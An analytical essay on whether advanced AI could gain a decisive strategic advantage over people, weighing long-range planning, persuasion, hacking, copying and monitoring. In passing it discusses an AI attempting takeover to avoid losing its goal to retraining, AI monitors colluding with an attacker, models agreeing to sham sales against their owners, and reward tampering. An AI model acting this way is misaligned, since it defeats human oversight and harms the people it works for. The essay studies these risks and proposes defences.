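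Developers may be able to train an AI to help with long-term plans without rewarding it for long-term scheming. On the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner described a method in which an overseer judges how useful each step is likely to be in the long run. The AI is rewarded for that approval immediately, and later rewards don't count towards the step. So an AI that sets up a way to tamper with its reward ten steps later gains nothing from the set-up unless the overseer approves of it. Lindner acknowledges that an AI may still use bad means to win approval within a single step.

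With this method, the AI's long-range judgement can't easily become much better than the overseer's. This limit matters little if premise 2 is right and extra ability adds little at long horizons. If the premise is wrong, the limit could be a large disadvantage, and competitors would be tempted to reward their AI for long-term results instead.

### Short plans that use the AI's strengths

An AI can pursue a long-term goal through short-term plans. One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay argued that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would choose simple short-term plans that rely on its strengths, such as breaking into computer systems. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI systems can therefore already do real harm with short-horizon skills.

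An AI that can do harm is still far from being able to dominate everyone else. If a takeover needed five successes in a row, each with an 80% chance, it would succeed only 33% of the time, and people could respond to any step they noticed. But poor odds may not deter an AI. If it expects its developer to retrain it soon, waiting could mean losing its goal, so it might try a plan that a careful strategist with more time would reject.

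People would also have AI to help them defend themselves. Barak and Edelman expect short-term AI to let people write far more software with a mathematical proof that it behaves as specified. Barak adds that hacking is a well-defined task because anyone can test whether a claimed vulnerability works, so defenders can train AI to find and repair weaknesses. Kosoy objects that a proof about software depends on its assumptions, so an attacker who finds a flaw in the hardware may get around it. She also asks how anyone could verify that measures against biological threats are foolproof.

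Christiano thinks computer security is unusual because defenders might eventually win even against a much more capable attacker, although he didn't think they could in 2022. He expected other weak points to be harder to protect. Premise 5 is therefore most plausible where defenders can test their defences quickly. It is weaker in areas like biological security, where a defender may not discover a gap until someone exploits it.

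### Persuasion and the idea of a human ceiling

An AI could also gain power by persuading people to help it. Barak and Edelman are sceptical, and note that being much cleverer than a dog or a child doesn't make it easy to get the dog to give up its bone or the child to give up a toy. A commenter replied that people are still better at this than other dogs are, since they can distract the dog or offer it something it likes more. Some people are also far more persuasive than others, partly because they are better at working out what the other person's position depends on.

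In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that chess is unusual in leaving so much room above human performance, and that in many other fields people are already close to the best possible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if those people work in teams with simple tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

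By the summer of 2026, AI had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters but had not clearly passed them, which is consistent with the forecasting prediction. The evidence on persuasion seems to fit the predicted limits less well. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

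Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that someone who gives to charity or changes their mind in a debate isn't necessarily acting against their own interests. That is fair, but the result still makes it hard to believe that human ability is a general ceiling on persuasion.

The size of the advantage also depends on whom the AI has to persuade. Suppose a canvasser gets 2 people in 100 to donate. An AI nearly three times as effective would get almost 6, and about 94 would still refuse. This would be a huge advantage for a campaign that contacts millions of people, but a much smaller one for an AI that needs the help of one particular general, who could also ask another AI for advice.

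Reeves accepts persuasion as a meaningful test of the "normal technology" view, although he wrote in AGI Friday in July 2026 that he still didn't believe AI was superhuman at persuasion. He rejects forecasting as a test because he expects AI to far surpass people in most other fields. If he is right, Barak and Edelman could be correct about the limits of long-range prediction, and AI could still gain an overwhelming lead in engineering or science.

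### Copies, coordination and unequal access

A developer can run many copies of an AI at once, which helps most with work that is easy to divide. A thousand copies can search a thousand programs for flaws in the time that one copy needs for one program. Copies help much less with a single difficult judgement, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging a million copies' answers still leaves about 80% of a single copy's error variance. Running more copies therefore increases an AI's advantage mainly in short-horizon work. How well a rival can match that advantage depends largely on how the computers are divided between the two sides.

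Barak and Edelman credit human progress mainly to cooperation, so they want to compare people, with all their tools and institutions, to an AI with its own. Kosoy replied that AI systems might cooperate far better than people do. People are limited in how much information they can exchange and how far they can trust each other, whereas AI systems might communicate much faster and even verify each other's trustworthiness.

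If AI systems can cooperate that well, the ones that are supposed to protect people may not be independent of the ones that threaten them. Suppose ten AI monitors each miss 20% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous action gets past all ten about one time in ten million. If all ten are copies of one model and miss the same things, it gets past them one time in five. If they share the attacker's goal, adding more of them doesn't help.

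Christiano's warning about defenders joining the attackers assumes that the defenders have long-term goals of their own, as he confirmed when Edelman asked. It also assumes that the systems could get what they want by working together. In the coffee simulation, some models agreed to sham sales and another always refused, so AI systems can cooperate against their owners' interests but don't always do so.

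Access to the best AI will also be unequal. If task time horizons double every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, people who get new systems six months late will have systems with about a third of the latest horizon. A developer can use a new system internally before anyone else has it. If such a system escaped its developer's control, most of the people defending against it would have weaker AI, even if all of them had AI that was good by the previous year's standards.

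A lead might also grow, because AI can help improve AI. Christiano suggested, as a conservative estimate, that doubling the research effort on AI might let developers reach the same performance with a quarter of the computing power. The same computers could then run four times as many AI researchers, who would complete the next doubling sooner. Barak and Edelman expect hard limits on what better software can achieve with given hardware. Christiano agrees that limits exist but thinks growth could become explosive before they matter. If so, a small lead in AI research could become a decisive strategic advantage without any unusual foresight.

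### When the advantage would be small and when it would be large

Advanced AI would probably have a small strategic advantage in a market like car manufacturing. Developing a new car and building a factory take years whoever is in charge, rivals can copy what works, and a company can usually survive a bad decision. An AI-run car maker would benefit from better long-range forecasts, but its competitors would see much of the same evidence and have time to react. This assumes that the competitors have AI of similar quality that does what they want.

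An advanced AI could have a very large advantage in a weekend-long contest over computer systems, especially if its developer has not yet released it. People would have little time to make decisions, their own AI would be weaker, and some of the monitors might be copies of the attacker. The AI would need to predict events only a few days ahead, so limits on long-range forecasting would give people almost no protection.

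An AI that understood its own strengths would try to turn a slow contest into a fast one. People can try to prevent this by giving defenders early access to new systems, using monitors from several developers and requiring human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Requiring a day's notice before anyone moves a large amount of computing power would hardly affect a company with a ten-year plan, but it would take away half the time of an attacker who had only a weekend to act.
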